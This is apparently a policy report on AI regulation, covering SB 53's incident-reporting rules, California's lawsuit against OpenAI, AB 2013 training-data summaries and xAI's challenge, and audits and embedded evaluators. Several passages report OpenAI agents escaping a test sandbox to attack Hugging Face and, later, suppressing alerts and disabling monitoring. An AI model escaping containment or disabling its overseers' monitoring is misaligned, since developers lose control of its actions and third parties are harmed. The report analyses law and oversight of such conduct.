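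The clause also excludes deception that occurs during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the text better. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability on a set task in a closed environment, not to test whether its models would deceive it or attack a real company. If every evaluation qualified for the exclusion, the legislature would have had no reason to add "designed to elicit this behavior".

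The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena thought would be the hardest condition to meet. The attack injured nobody and caused limited financial harm, far short of the mass casualties or enormous losses that the statute describes.

A reasonable counterargument is that the July attack involved two dangers covered by SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. An incident that combines both is some evidence that a disaster has become more likely.

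But the statute doesn't define a baseline for the increase. If OpenAI already believed its models could carry out serious cyberattacks, it could argue that the incident only confirmed a risk it knew about.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That is a fair description of the law, but it doesn't explain how the office applied the deception clause. The attorney general can disagree with the office, but a case against OpenAI for failing to report would be awkward when the office that receives the reports has said none was due.

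New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical words, so the same doubts would arise there once their laws apply in January 2027. Their 72-hour reporting deadline applies only if the developer has a duty to report.

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the definition requires a developer to establish whether a model deceived it, and how much the risk has increased, before it knows whether it must report. But the legislature required reports partly so that officials could investigate such questions.

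A mandatory report would also have given the state very little information. Arnold and Llerena note that existing laws require little more than the incident's date and a brief summary. They wanted to know how hard it was for the agents to escape, whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings and how quickly it detected the breach. OpenAI's voluntary account was probably more detailed than anything SB 53 would have required.

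A later incident may fit the definition better. Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. The definition would still require that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased. Because reports to the state are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

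Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was openly known when the law passed that none of the frontier companies met its thresholds for an incident report. If so, the lack of a report doesn't show whether a company is complying, a problem that New York City's hiring law shares.

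### From subpoena to lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company on September 30, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco, less than four months after OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. That was quick for a large regulatory case. In early December, the European Commission was still assessing OpenAI's replies to its questions.

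The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The legal grounds named in the caption are California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community or many people share.

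The complaint's caption and opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53. The state requests the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, not SB 53's maximum of $1 million. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaches another statute. The attorney general could argue, for example, that OpenAI had failed to follow its published framework. That claim would not depend on whether the attack was reportable.

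Under the older laws, the attorney general does not have to fit the attack into SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, or prove which sentence of a framework OpenAI broke. The court can also go beyond civil penalties, which are all that SB 53's enforcement clause provides for. California wants it to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices, abate the nuisance, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

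A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than the fines. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement, or every person who saw one. But an order would set a standard for OpenAI's conduct, which California gave up doing by statute when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53. The judge's standard would apply only to OpenAI and would come after an attack had already happened.

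A lawsuit may also take years. A public nuisance case that California cities and counties brought against lead paint makers began in 2000 and settled in 2019. The state could ask for an interim order before trial, but it would have to persuade a judge that the matter was too urgent to wait.

Other states have also turned to general law, which they can invoke without a frontier AI law of their own. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which a coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes.

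### What OpenAI told the state and the public

The complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding information as well as testing its models unsafely. According to the attorney general, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

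The attorney general says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described some of the incidents in general terms. OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office.

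Both accounts could be largely true. A company can publish a great deal about one attack while saying little about dozens of smaller incidents. The difference between 80 and 27 may also be less damning than it looks, because OpenAI might have used a broader definition when it answered investigators, or might still have been preparing to disclose some incidents. No court has yet tested these allegations.

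The independent report covered only what OpenAI had agreed to. Mission Local says that METR and Redwood examined 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they did not examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem, which are some of the main questions in the lawsuit.

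The figure of 80 became public because the attorney general investigated and then sued. SB 53's reporting duty would probably have revealed few of those incidents, even if OpenAI had fully complied. Incidents during testing that hurt nobody count only if they meet every condition in the deception clause.

### Published promises as evidence

The attorney general's deception claim depends on OpenAI's public statements. According to the complaint, OpenAI repeatedly said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. The state alleges that these statements misled customers and the public because OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and went ahead with its tests despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

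OpenAI's promises therefore gave the state some of the material for its case, as supporters of disclosure would expect. Even a voluntary statement can have legal consequences if it turns out to be false. If OpenAI had never described its safeguards, the attorney general could still have claimed that the testing created a public nuisance, but would have had much less evidence of deception.

SB 53 may deserve little of the credit. According to the complaint, OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and repeatedly assured people that it had appropriate safeguards. Many of those assurances probably predate the law. To show that SB 53 contributed, the state would have to rely on a statement that OpenAI made because the law required it, such as a passage about internal use in its framework. No such statement appears in the complaint's opening paragraphs.

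SB 53 could matter more in future. A company that has just faced a deception suit has a good reason to say less about safety, and the Unfair Competition Law would generally let it stay silent. SB 53 would still require a large frontier developer's framework to cover all ten topics, and the state could sue under the Unfair Competition Law if what the company says is misleading.

But vague wording protects a company here, as it does under an adherence duty. If a company says only that it takes security seriously, a court may well decide that no reasonable person would have relied on the statement.

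The suit may also discourage voluntary disclosure of incidents. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's own October disclosure about agents that could disable its monitoring. It also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both were useful to the public and are now evidence against OpenAI. A rival that found the same problems and kept quiet would have given the attorney general less evidence.

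Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that voluntary reporting exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than uncooperative ones. A broader duty to report would reduce that disadvantage, because companies that now stay quiet would have to disclose their incidents too.

### Proposals to amend SB 53

That may help explain why OpenAI wants a stronger SB 53. Its leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the July attack they publicly called for California to strengthen the law that replaced it. OpenAI had already attracted most of the public criticism over loss of control, so it had relatively little to lose from a rule that made its competitors report similar incidents. The request could also be sincere. Anthropic made a comparable argument about competitors when it supported SB 53 in 2025.

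Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, seems to have become more critical of the compromise over the summer. In July, he told KQED that SB 53 was "meaningful and impactful" but that the work was unfinished. In September, he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack and that critics had been wrong to dismiss the concerns behind it as science fiction. He was running for Congress partly on AI safety, so he had a political interest in saying that events had vindicated him.

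SB 1047's text gives his claim some support. It defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through any of several events, such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request or a critical failure of the developer's controls. The state did not have to prove injury or deception. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack had increased the risk of critical harm, but it would have had fewer other conditions to dispute.

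It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Calvin argues that it would have led to mandatory audits and required companies to take more precautions against losing control of their models. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have put state AI policy about two years ahead. But auditors might have missed the flaws in OpenAI's test environment, and OpenAI might have believed its precautions were reasonable until they failed. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, said they did not regret doing so, and Khanna wanted federal regulation instead.

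Arnold and Llerena propose changes to SB 53 that would leave the rest of the law alone. Developers would have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. They would also have to report events that revealed unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in dangerous fields or security failures. An agency could adjust these categories by regulation as people learned which incidents mattered, and it could investigate when a report left important questions unanswered. To keep the burden down, a developer could send a simple notice at first and a fuller report once it had dealt with the problem.

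These proposals would have covered the Hugging Face attack. A wider duty to report access to model weights was cut from SB 53 before it passed. Restoring it would not have covered the attack, which involved the behavior of OpenAI's models, not access to their weights.

A wider reporting duty could discourage companies from looking for problems, since a developer that runs fewer tests will have fewer surprises to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum testing requirements and letting companies anonymise and combine some of their reports. Such requirements would be a substantive duty, so California would have to accept some of what it rejected in 2024 to make incident reporting work. The number of reports seems a smaller problem. Eighty short notices from a leading developer would not overwhelm a state agency, and the agency might find a pattern across them that it could not see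 in any single notice.

Governor Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But no agency can widen the definition of a critical safety incident by itself, so the legislature would have to pass any change.

Mission Local's September account reports that OpenAI called for a stronger law but mentions no amendment to the reporting threshold. When Snow testified on August 10, the legislature had three weeks left to pass ordinary bills that session. The next session opens on December 7, 2026, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, almost eighteen months after the attack. An urgency measure could take effect immediately, but it would need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

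## Training data: disclosures that meet the letter of the law and reveal little

California's training data law, AB 2013, has been in force as long as SB 53, and the leading developers have posted the summaries it requires. A novelist who reads all of them still can't find out whether any company trained a model on her books. Earlier enforcement might not help her, because the companies may already comply with the law.

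### Formal compliance, breach and false disclosure

*Formal compliance* means producing the required document but giving readers little information they can use. Suppose a developer trained a model on 200,000 novels copied without permission. If it posts no summary, it is in breach. If it writes that its training data is entirely in the public domain, the disclosure is false. If it writes that it used publicly available text, some of which may be under copyright, it complies formally, because the statement is true but novelists learn nothing new from it.

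A vague summary is legally safer than a missing or false one. Anyone can notice a missing summary, and a false one could count as fraud under California's Unfair Competition Law. But AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary" of the datasets and doesn't define how much detail is enough, so it is hard to tell whether a vague summary breaks the law.

The legislature added some of this vagueness deliberately. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the bill changed after opponents objected that it was technically impractical and would expose trade secrets. An early version required "a description" of the data. Committee amendments reduced this to a high-level summary, and the Senate later let developers give the number of data points in general ranges.

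### What California and the EU ask for

The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary of training content, and the Commission published a template for it in July 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces AB 2013's twelve topics, and the table shows them beside the European template.

| Topic | AB 2013 | EU template |
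|---|---|---|
| Sources | The sources or owners of the datasets | Large public datasets by name; the web domains that supplied the most scraped content; other private data in general terms |
| Purpose | How the datasets serve the system's intended purpose | Not asked |
| Size | Number of data points, in ranges if necessary | One of three broad ranges for each kind of content |
| Kind of data | Types of data points | Text, images, audio, video and so on |
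| Copyright | Whether the data includes protected material or is all in the public domain | How the provider respects copyright holders' opt-outs |
| Licences | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Whether it has licences from rights holders |
| Personal information | Whether the datasets include any | Whether it trained on data from its own users |
| Aggregate consumer information | Whether the datasets include any | Not asked |
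| Cleaning | What the developer changed, and why | How it removed illegal content |
| Collection dates | The period, and whether collection continues | The period for scraped data; the latest date for any data |
| First use | When the developer first used each dataset | Not asked |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it | Whether it did, and which models generated it |

The row on sources matters most to copyright holders. A provider in Europe has to list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, measured by the amount of content it took, while a small company may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A national newspaper can check the list for its website, but a small blog probably won't appear even if it was scraped, because nine in ten scraped domains are left off.

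On other points, the European form is just as loose as California's law. Its middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so two providers could tick the same box even if one trained its model on 10,000 times as much text as the other.

California's law covers more topics but provides no form. Each developer decides how to organize its answers and how much detail to give, so the answers are hard to compare. Neither law requires a list of individual works.

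### What readers can learn from the published summaries

OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources: "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access", material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI also says it began collecting the data around 2018 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

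A novelist can learn from OpenAI's disclosure only that anything on the open web may have been used for training. The phrase about third parties could cover a newspaper archive or a medical database. A researcher may want to know whether a model was trained on the exam questions that its developer used to score it, a problem called benchmark contamination. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes researchers who warned the court that undisclosed training data can conceal this problem. A list of broad sources doesn't reveal it either. The disclosure is slightly more useful to a privacy regulator, because OpenAI has confirmed in writing that it trains on what users provide, and an official could follow up with questions.

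Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube to its Gemini models. "Datasets may include or reference material that is subject to copyright", it wrote, adding that it uses such data "under applicable licenses or pursuant to law". AB 2013 requires developers to say whether the data includes protected material, but "may include" would be accurate whether a company had used a single copyrighted photograph or a million books. The phrase "pursuant to law" is also uninformative, because authors and developers are still fighting in court over whether the law permits training on copyrighted work without a licence. Google was more direct about privacy, writing that some of its datasets include personal information, aggregate consumer information or both.

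Shen and colleagues find Anthropic's summary the most detailed of the three. Anthropic tries to cover all the required topics and gives some account of how it acquired and processed its data. But they conclude that none of the three summaries is specific enough to guarantee the protection of copyright or personal data, or to support changes in how developers train their models. No summary could guarantee protection by itself, so this is a severe test. By their account, though, the novelist would not get an answer to her much simpler question either.

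A disclosure law can change what a company publishes before anyone enforces it. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to block AB 2013 on December 29, 2025. It posted a limited summary the next day, two days before the duty began, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI would hardly have published then without the law, since it was asking a court to excuse it from publishing. So AB 2013 constrained xAI, in this report's sense, although it contains no penalty. But the summary names broad groups of data, much as OpenAI's does, and xAI said it revealed no trade secrets.

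### Three gaps between disclosure and protection

Shen and colleagues blame poor results like these on three mistakes by lawmakers. They call the first a *specification gap*, meaning that the law requires information that can't achieve the law's purpose. For each of the usual reasons for wanting data transparency, they worked out the least that a developer would have to reveal. A general statement is enough for somebody who wants to avoid products trained on personal data. Somebody who wants to know whether a model was trained on her own name or book needs what they call membership access, a way to submit an item and get a yes or no. No current policy requires membership access. An auditor checking whether the data represents the population needs a large random sample or the whole dataset.

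Even saying whether a text was in the training data is harder than it sounds. A search for exact wording misses paraphrases and translations. A model can also assemble a passage word for word from fragments, so reciting a paragraph does not prove that the model was trained on the whole paragraph.

The second mistake Shen and colleagues identify is an *enforcement gap*. They mean that nobody makes sure companies disclose, or that what they disclose is true, not that enforcement is delayed. Their main evidence comes from American food labels, which many advocates of AI transparency have taken as a model. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels this way. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions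 over misleading labels.

Nobody can reliably confirm from a finished model alone how many data points its developer used or whether people consented to the use of their data. AB 2013 also does not assign a particular agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues doubt that the state has the expertise to do so, although Popular AI reports that California's Justice Department has since requested money to monitor and enforce the law.

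The *impact gap* refers to the ways a disclosure can fail even when it is accurate and sufficient. Readers may not understand it. They may have no better product to switch to, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can. Or companies may respond in a way that nobody wanted. When American law made food companies declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company was less likely to be penalised for declaring too much sesame than too little. People with the allergy then had fewer foods to choose from. Google's "may include" wording works the same way. If every developer warns that its data might contain copyrighted work, the warning protects the developers, but buyers learn nothing from it.

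The specification gap seems the most damaging of the three for AB 2013, because better enforcement would produce more summaries like those OpenAI and Google have already posted.

### Why saying little can be cheaper

A developer also has a financial reason to stay vague. An informative summary can help people sue over copyright or privacy. An uninformative one would be penalized under the Unfair Competition Law, and Shen and colleagues put that penalty at up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can't collect the penalty. They can only ask for restitution or a court order, and they must first show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, not just because of the training. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally choose not to comply.

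Suppose a developer trained on a collection of 100,000 copyrighted books and is deciding whether to name it. If the developer loses a copyright case over those books, the minimum damages under US law are normally $750 a work, or $75 million in total. If naming the collection raises the chance of losing such a case by five percentage points, the expected cost of naming it is $3.75 million. Suppose also that if the developer stays vague, there is a 30% chance that the state sues and wins.

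| How the court counts violations | Total penalty | Expected cost of staying vague |
|---|---|---|
| One summary, one violation | $2,500 | $750 |
| One for each day in a year | $912,500 | $273,750 |
| One for each of a million users | $2.5 billion | $750 million |

Whether it is cheaper for the developer to stay vague or name the books depends on how a court counts violations. Staying vague is cheaper unless the court finds more than 5,000. If the court counts violations by the day, staying vague would be cheaper even if the penalty were certain and immediate, so faster, more certain enforcement would not change the developer's choice.

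The five percentage points matter almost as much. If authors have already sued and can make the company hand over a list of its data, naming the collection in public adds little to the risk. If the courts decide that training on books is fair use, which needs no permission, the expected copyright cost of disclosure falls to almost nothing. That cost could also be far higher than in the example, since damages for wilful infringement can reach $150,000 a work. A developer that licensed all its data doesn't face this risk and might be glad to advertise the fact.

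The comparison also leaves out court orders. A judge could make the developer publish a fuller summary that names the books, even after it has paid the penalty.

In Europe, the calculation could have the opposite result, because the maximum fine is far more than the $3.75 million in the example. The template also makes a thin summary easier to challenge, because an official can point to an empty box. But a provider that fills in every box and omits an embarrassing dataset will be caught only if somebody already knows about the dataset.

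### xAI's case against the law

xAI's lawsuit against California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes three constitutional claims. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets them out:

- **Trade secrets.** Information about datasets is valuable property, and forcing a company to publish it without compensation is a taking that the Fifth Amendment forbids.
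- **Compelled speech.** The First Amendment protects companies from having to speak as well as from being silenced, and AB 2013 makes xAI speak about how it builds its models.
- **Vagueness.** The law does not make clear which systems and datasets it covers or how much detail a developer has to give, so companies must reveal too much to be safe.

California replied that the law does not require anyone to disclose trade secrets, that it covers only factual, commercial information, and that it gives enough guidance, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026).

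On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. He also addressed the vagueness claim, noting that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

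The speech claim came closest to succeeding. xAI wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling reason and a rule closely fitted to it. Few laws survive that test. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people choose a product, and applied an intermediate test. That test requires the law to directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information, but he also found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this claim once both sides had produced evidence.

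xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on November 18. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. By November 28, the court had not published a decision.

California's best defence of AB 2013 also makes the law harder to enforce against thin summaries. To defeat the trade secret claim, the state's lawyers tell the court that the law asks only for high-level descriptions. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of the state, likewise compares the summary to an ingredient label and says that developers need not produce the datasets themselves. If California later sued a developer for writing too little, the developer could quote the state's brief. Lenient enforcement would in turn help the state's defence. As Sokhansanj (2026)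 points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, xAI will struggle to argue that complying would give away anything valuable if the attorney general accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's.

### How a lawsuit delays enforcement without suspending the law

No court has suspended AB 2013, so every developer it covers, including xAI, must still publish training data disclosures. The attorney general could sue one of them now, but the pending appeal gives him reasons to wait.

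To win a case over a thin summary, the attorney general would have to tell a judge how much detail "high-level" requires. Demanding a lot of detail while the Ninth Circuit considers the law would strengthen xAI's trade secret claim, but he would give up most of what the law might achieve if he demanded little. Any case he started might also fail if the Ninth Circuit then ruled against the law. In January, Sokhansanj noted that the attorney general had issued no guidance and brought no enforcement action.

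A serious lawsuit against a disclosure rule lowers the expected penalty for breaking it, because the rule is less likely to survive and probably also less likely to be enforced in the meantime. Developers can see this, so a company that has posted a vague summary has little reason to improve it before it knows what the courts will require.

The wait could be long, because the appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the Ninth Circuit decides. If California wins the appeal, the two sides will resume gathering evidence on whether xAI's datasets are secret and whether the summaries help consumers. A trial and a second appeal could follow.

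California could perhaps have avoided the suit by promising not to enforce the law against xAI. Bernal allowed the company to sue partly because the state would not rule out enforcement. But such a promise would have given every other developer reason to think it could ignore the law too.

The case may also affect laws that xAI has not challenged. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling on speech could threaten the disclosure duties in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, while a ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who worked on the brief supporting California, expects the courts to lean towards the state. He worries more that companies will keep asking for injunctions, causing laws to pause and resume unpredictably.

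The court could also uphold some of AB 2013's twelve topics and block others. In November, it let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Questions with a simple factual answer, such as whether a developer licensed its data, look easier to defend than an open-ended demand for its sources.

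### The case for limited disclosure

Developers have some good reasons to keep their training data private. A model's quality depends heavily on that data, and companies spend a great deal looking for sources that rivals have missed. In its complaint, xAI argued that if OpenAI discovered xAI was using an important dataset OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it, and that xAI would do the same in OpenAI's position (PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*). If finding good data brings no lasting advantage, companies will spend less on finding it.

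AB 2013 also covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before it passed. Developers of the earlier models chose their training data with no reason to expect they would have to describe it, which Sokhansanj thinks could strengthen their trade secret claims.

A precise, up-to-date list of sources would also weaken security, because it would show attackers which websites to plant text on in the hope of corrupting a developer's next model. A statement that the developer uses the public web would not give them that information.

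These arguments are strongest against detailed disclosure, which AB 2013 may not require. LawAI, the think tank that published Sokhansanj's commentary, explains that a company can more easily claim trade secrecy for "nuts and bolts" information, such as a recipe, than for a general description that reveals little. For example, a company can disclose that a dataset contains copyrighted books without revealing to rivals which books. Some disclosures may also embarrass a company without revealing any secrets, and trade secret law was not meant to protect companies from copyright claims.

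A legislature can also separate what the public sees from what the government sees. Oregon makes drug companies report information to a state agency, which publishes it unless it is a trade secret. SB 53's redactions and the AI Act's confidential technical documentation protect secrets similarly. AB 2013 instead requires developers to put every disclosure on a website, so a developer that wants to keep a detail from its rivals must also keep it from the state.

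Confidential reporting would let a developer name its datasets to an official without giving rivals a list to copy. It would help the novelist less, because she can't base a claim on a document she isn't allowed to read. She would need the official to tell her whether her book was used, or a search tool that returned a yes or no for a single book. Shen and colleagues caution that such a tool would be costly and might reveal how a developer builds its models. But it would reveal much less than a full list of sources, and it would give her an answer she can't find in any of the published summaries.

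## Checking disclosures and acting before a fine

An inspector with access to a developer's files could find out within days whether its training summary was true, but the state might still need years to fine the company for a false one. Even a regulator that could impose fines overnight couldn't act until somebody told it that the summary was false.

Proposals to strengthen disclosure laws often treat slow detection and slow enforcement as one problem. Audits, embedded evaluators and whistleblower laws shorten the time a breach stays hidden. Court orders and the power to take a model off the market shorten the time between finding a breach and making the company act. A law can address one delay without the other. California can sue from the first day but dropped its audits, while Anthropic has let in outside evaluators who cannot penalise it.

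### Annual audits

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and publish a redacted report. These audits limit how long a breach can stay hidden, provided the auditor checks the relevant practices. But if a developer breaks a promise the day after an audit ends, the next audit may not start for a year.

The auditor mostly checks whether the developer follows its own framework, so a company with a vague framework should pass easily. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor also has a reason not to find too many problems. A bipartisan bill in Congress would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license the auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Industry critics have objected to the bill's "aggressive auditing regime".

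The Great American AI Act, a draft federal law, would require audits every six months (*Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act*, 2026). That would halve the average wait for the next audit but cost more, and auditors with less time for each visit might check less.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works in a developer's office doesn't have to wait for the next audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a team from METR much the same access as employees. METR is the nonprofit that co-wrote the report on the Hugging Face attack. Six of its staff work with company equipment and can use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*,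 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Evaluators with as much access as METR's team could detect a breach in days rather than months. They could check a model report against the test records the week it came out, and they might notice a skipped risk assessment, which outsiders can rarely detect.

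Redaction limits how much of this reaches the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

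METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. Readers know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns, but they have to trust METR's assessment of it. Without that right, they couldn't tell an unredacted report from one the company had heavily redacted.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it followed the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants.

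The point about access still stands, although Gyges made it a month before Anthropic announced the arrangement and METR has since published a report that openly describes its own redactions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor, and the supervisor's agency can order the bank to change. An evaluator who could lose access next month has neither advantage. A law requiring developers to admit evaluators would secure their access, but it wouldn't give METR more staff or change how many friends it has at Anthropic.

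Embedding outsiders also creates a security risk, because each team with access to a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### Employees who report a breach

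Employees already work inside the developer, so they need no access agreement to check its disclosures. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers or violations, and it requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If employees trust these protections, the state could learn of a false statement within days, at very little public expense.

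*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final law protects only staff who work on critical safety risks, so it leaves out a salesperson who knows that a safety claim is false, and perhaps an engineer who trained the model.

The damage from narrowing the law depends on what the person wants to report. California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who tells the government about a suspected violation of a statute, so an engineer who reports a false statement about testing can rely on it even if SB 53 doesn't cover the engineer's job. But SB 53 also protects covered staff who report a serious danger that breaks no law, and an engineer it doesn't cover may have no protection for that kind of report. A contractor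 could be unprotected for both kinds.

Employees who speak up risk their careers even when the law protects them. They can sue if they lose their jobs, but a lawsuit may not help them find another one in a small industry where everyone knows who spoke up.

### What the AI Office can do before it fines anyone

Besides issuing fines, the EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and require corrections. Christoph describes these powers as designed to escalate. An evaluation can include access to the source code, and in an extreme case the Office can make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

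Demanding documents and evaluating a model help the Office find a breach sooner. A withdrawal order directly reduces a company's revenue, and it can cost the company more than a fine. A company that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU and has to withdraw all its models from that market would lose 3% of its yearly worldwide revenue in about 55 days. That is the most that Article 101 lets the Commission fine a large provider of general-purpose models.

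That severity makes the power hard to use. Businesses that built products on the model would suffer too, and a court would expect the Commission to show that a milder measure wouldn't work. The Office would more plausibly respond to one false sentence about testing by ordering the provider to correct it and finish the test.

The AI Act treats obstruction as a separate breach, so the Commission can fine a provider for refusing its requests or misleading it even if the provider has otherwise obeyed the law. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for obstruction as for other breaches, although Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

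A guilty company has less to gain from refusing to answer when the maximum fine for refusing equals the maximum for the breach itself. If refusing could cost only 1% and the documents would prove a breach that carries a 3% fine, the company would save money by refusing.

A regulator's questions may also change companies' conduct without a fine. According to Christoph, platforms that might have treated the Digital Services Act as a formality took it more seriously once they saw the Commission request information and publish preliminary findings, before it had fined anyone. Christoph does not measure this effect, but it might be possible to measure it in how developers respond to the AI Office's first letters.

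### Daily penalties

A daily penalty keeps a company from benefiting from delay, though it doesn't speed up detection or enforcement. Under SB 53, a $1 million fine costs the company less in today's money the longer the case takes. At $1 million a day, a breach that stays hidden for a year would cost $365 million. Even if the company discounts future costs at 15% a year, the present value of the total penalty keeps rising for about seven years.

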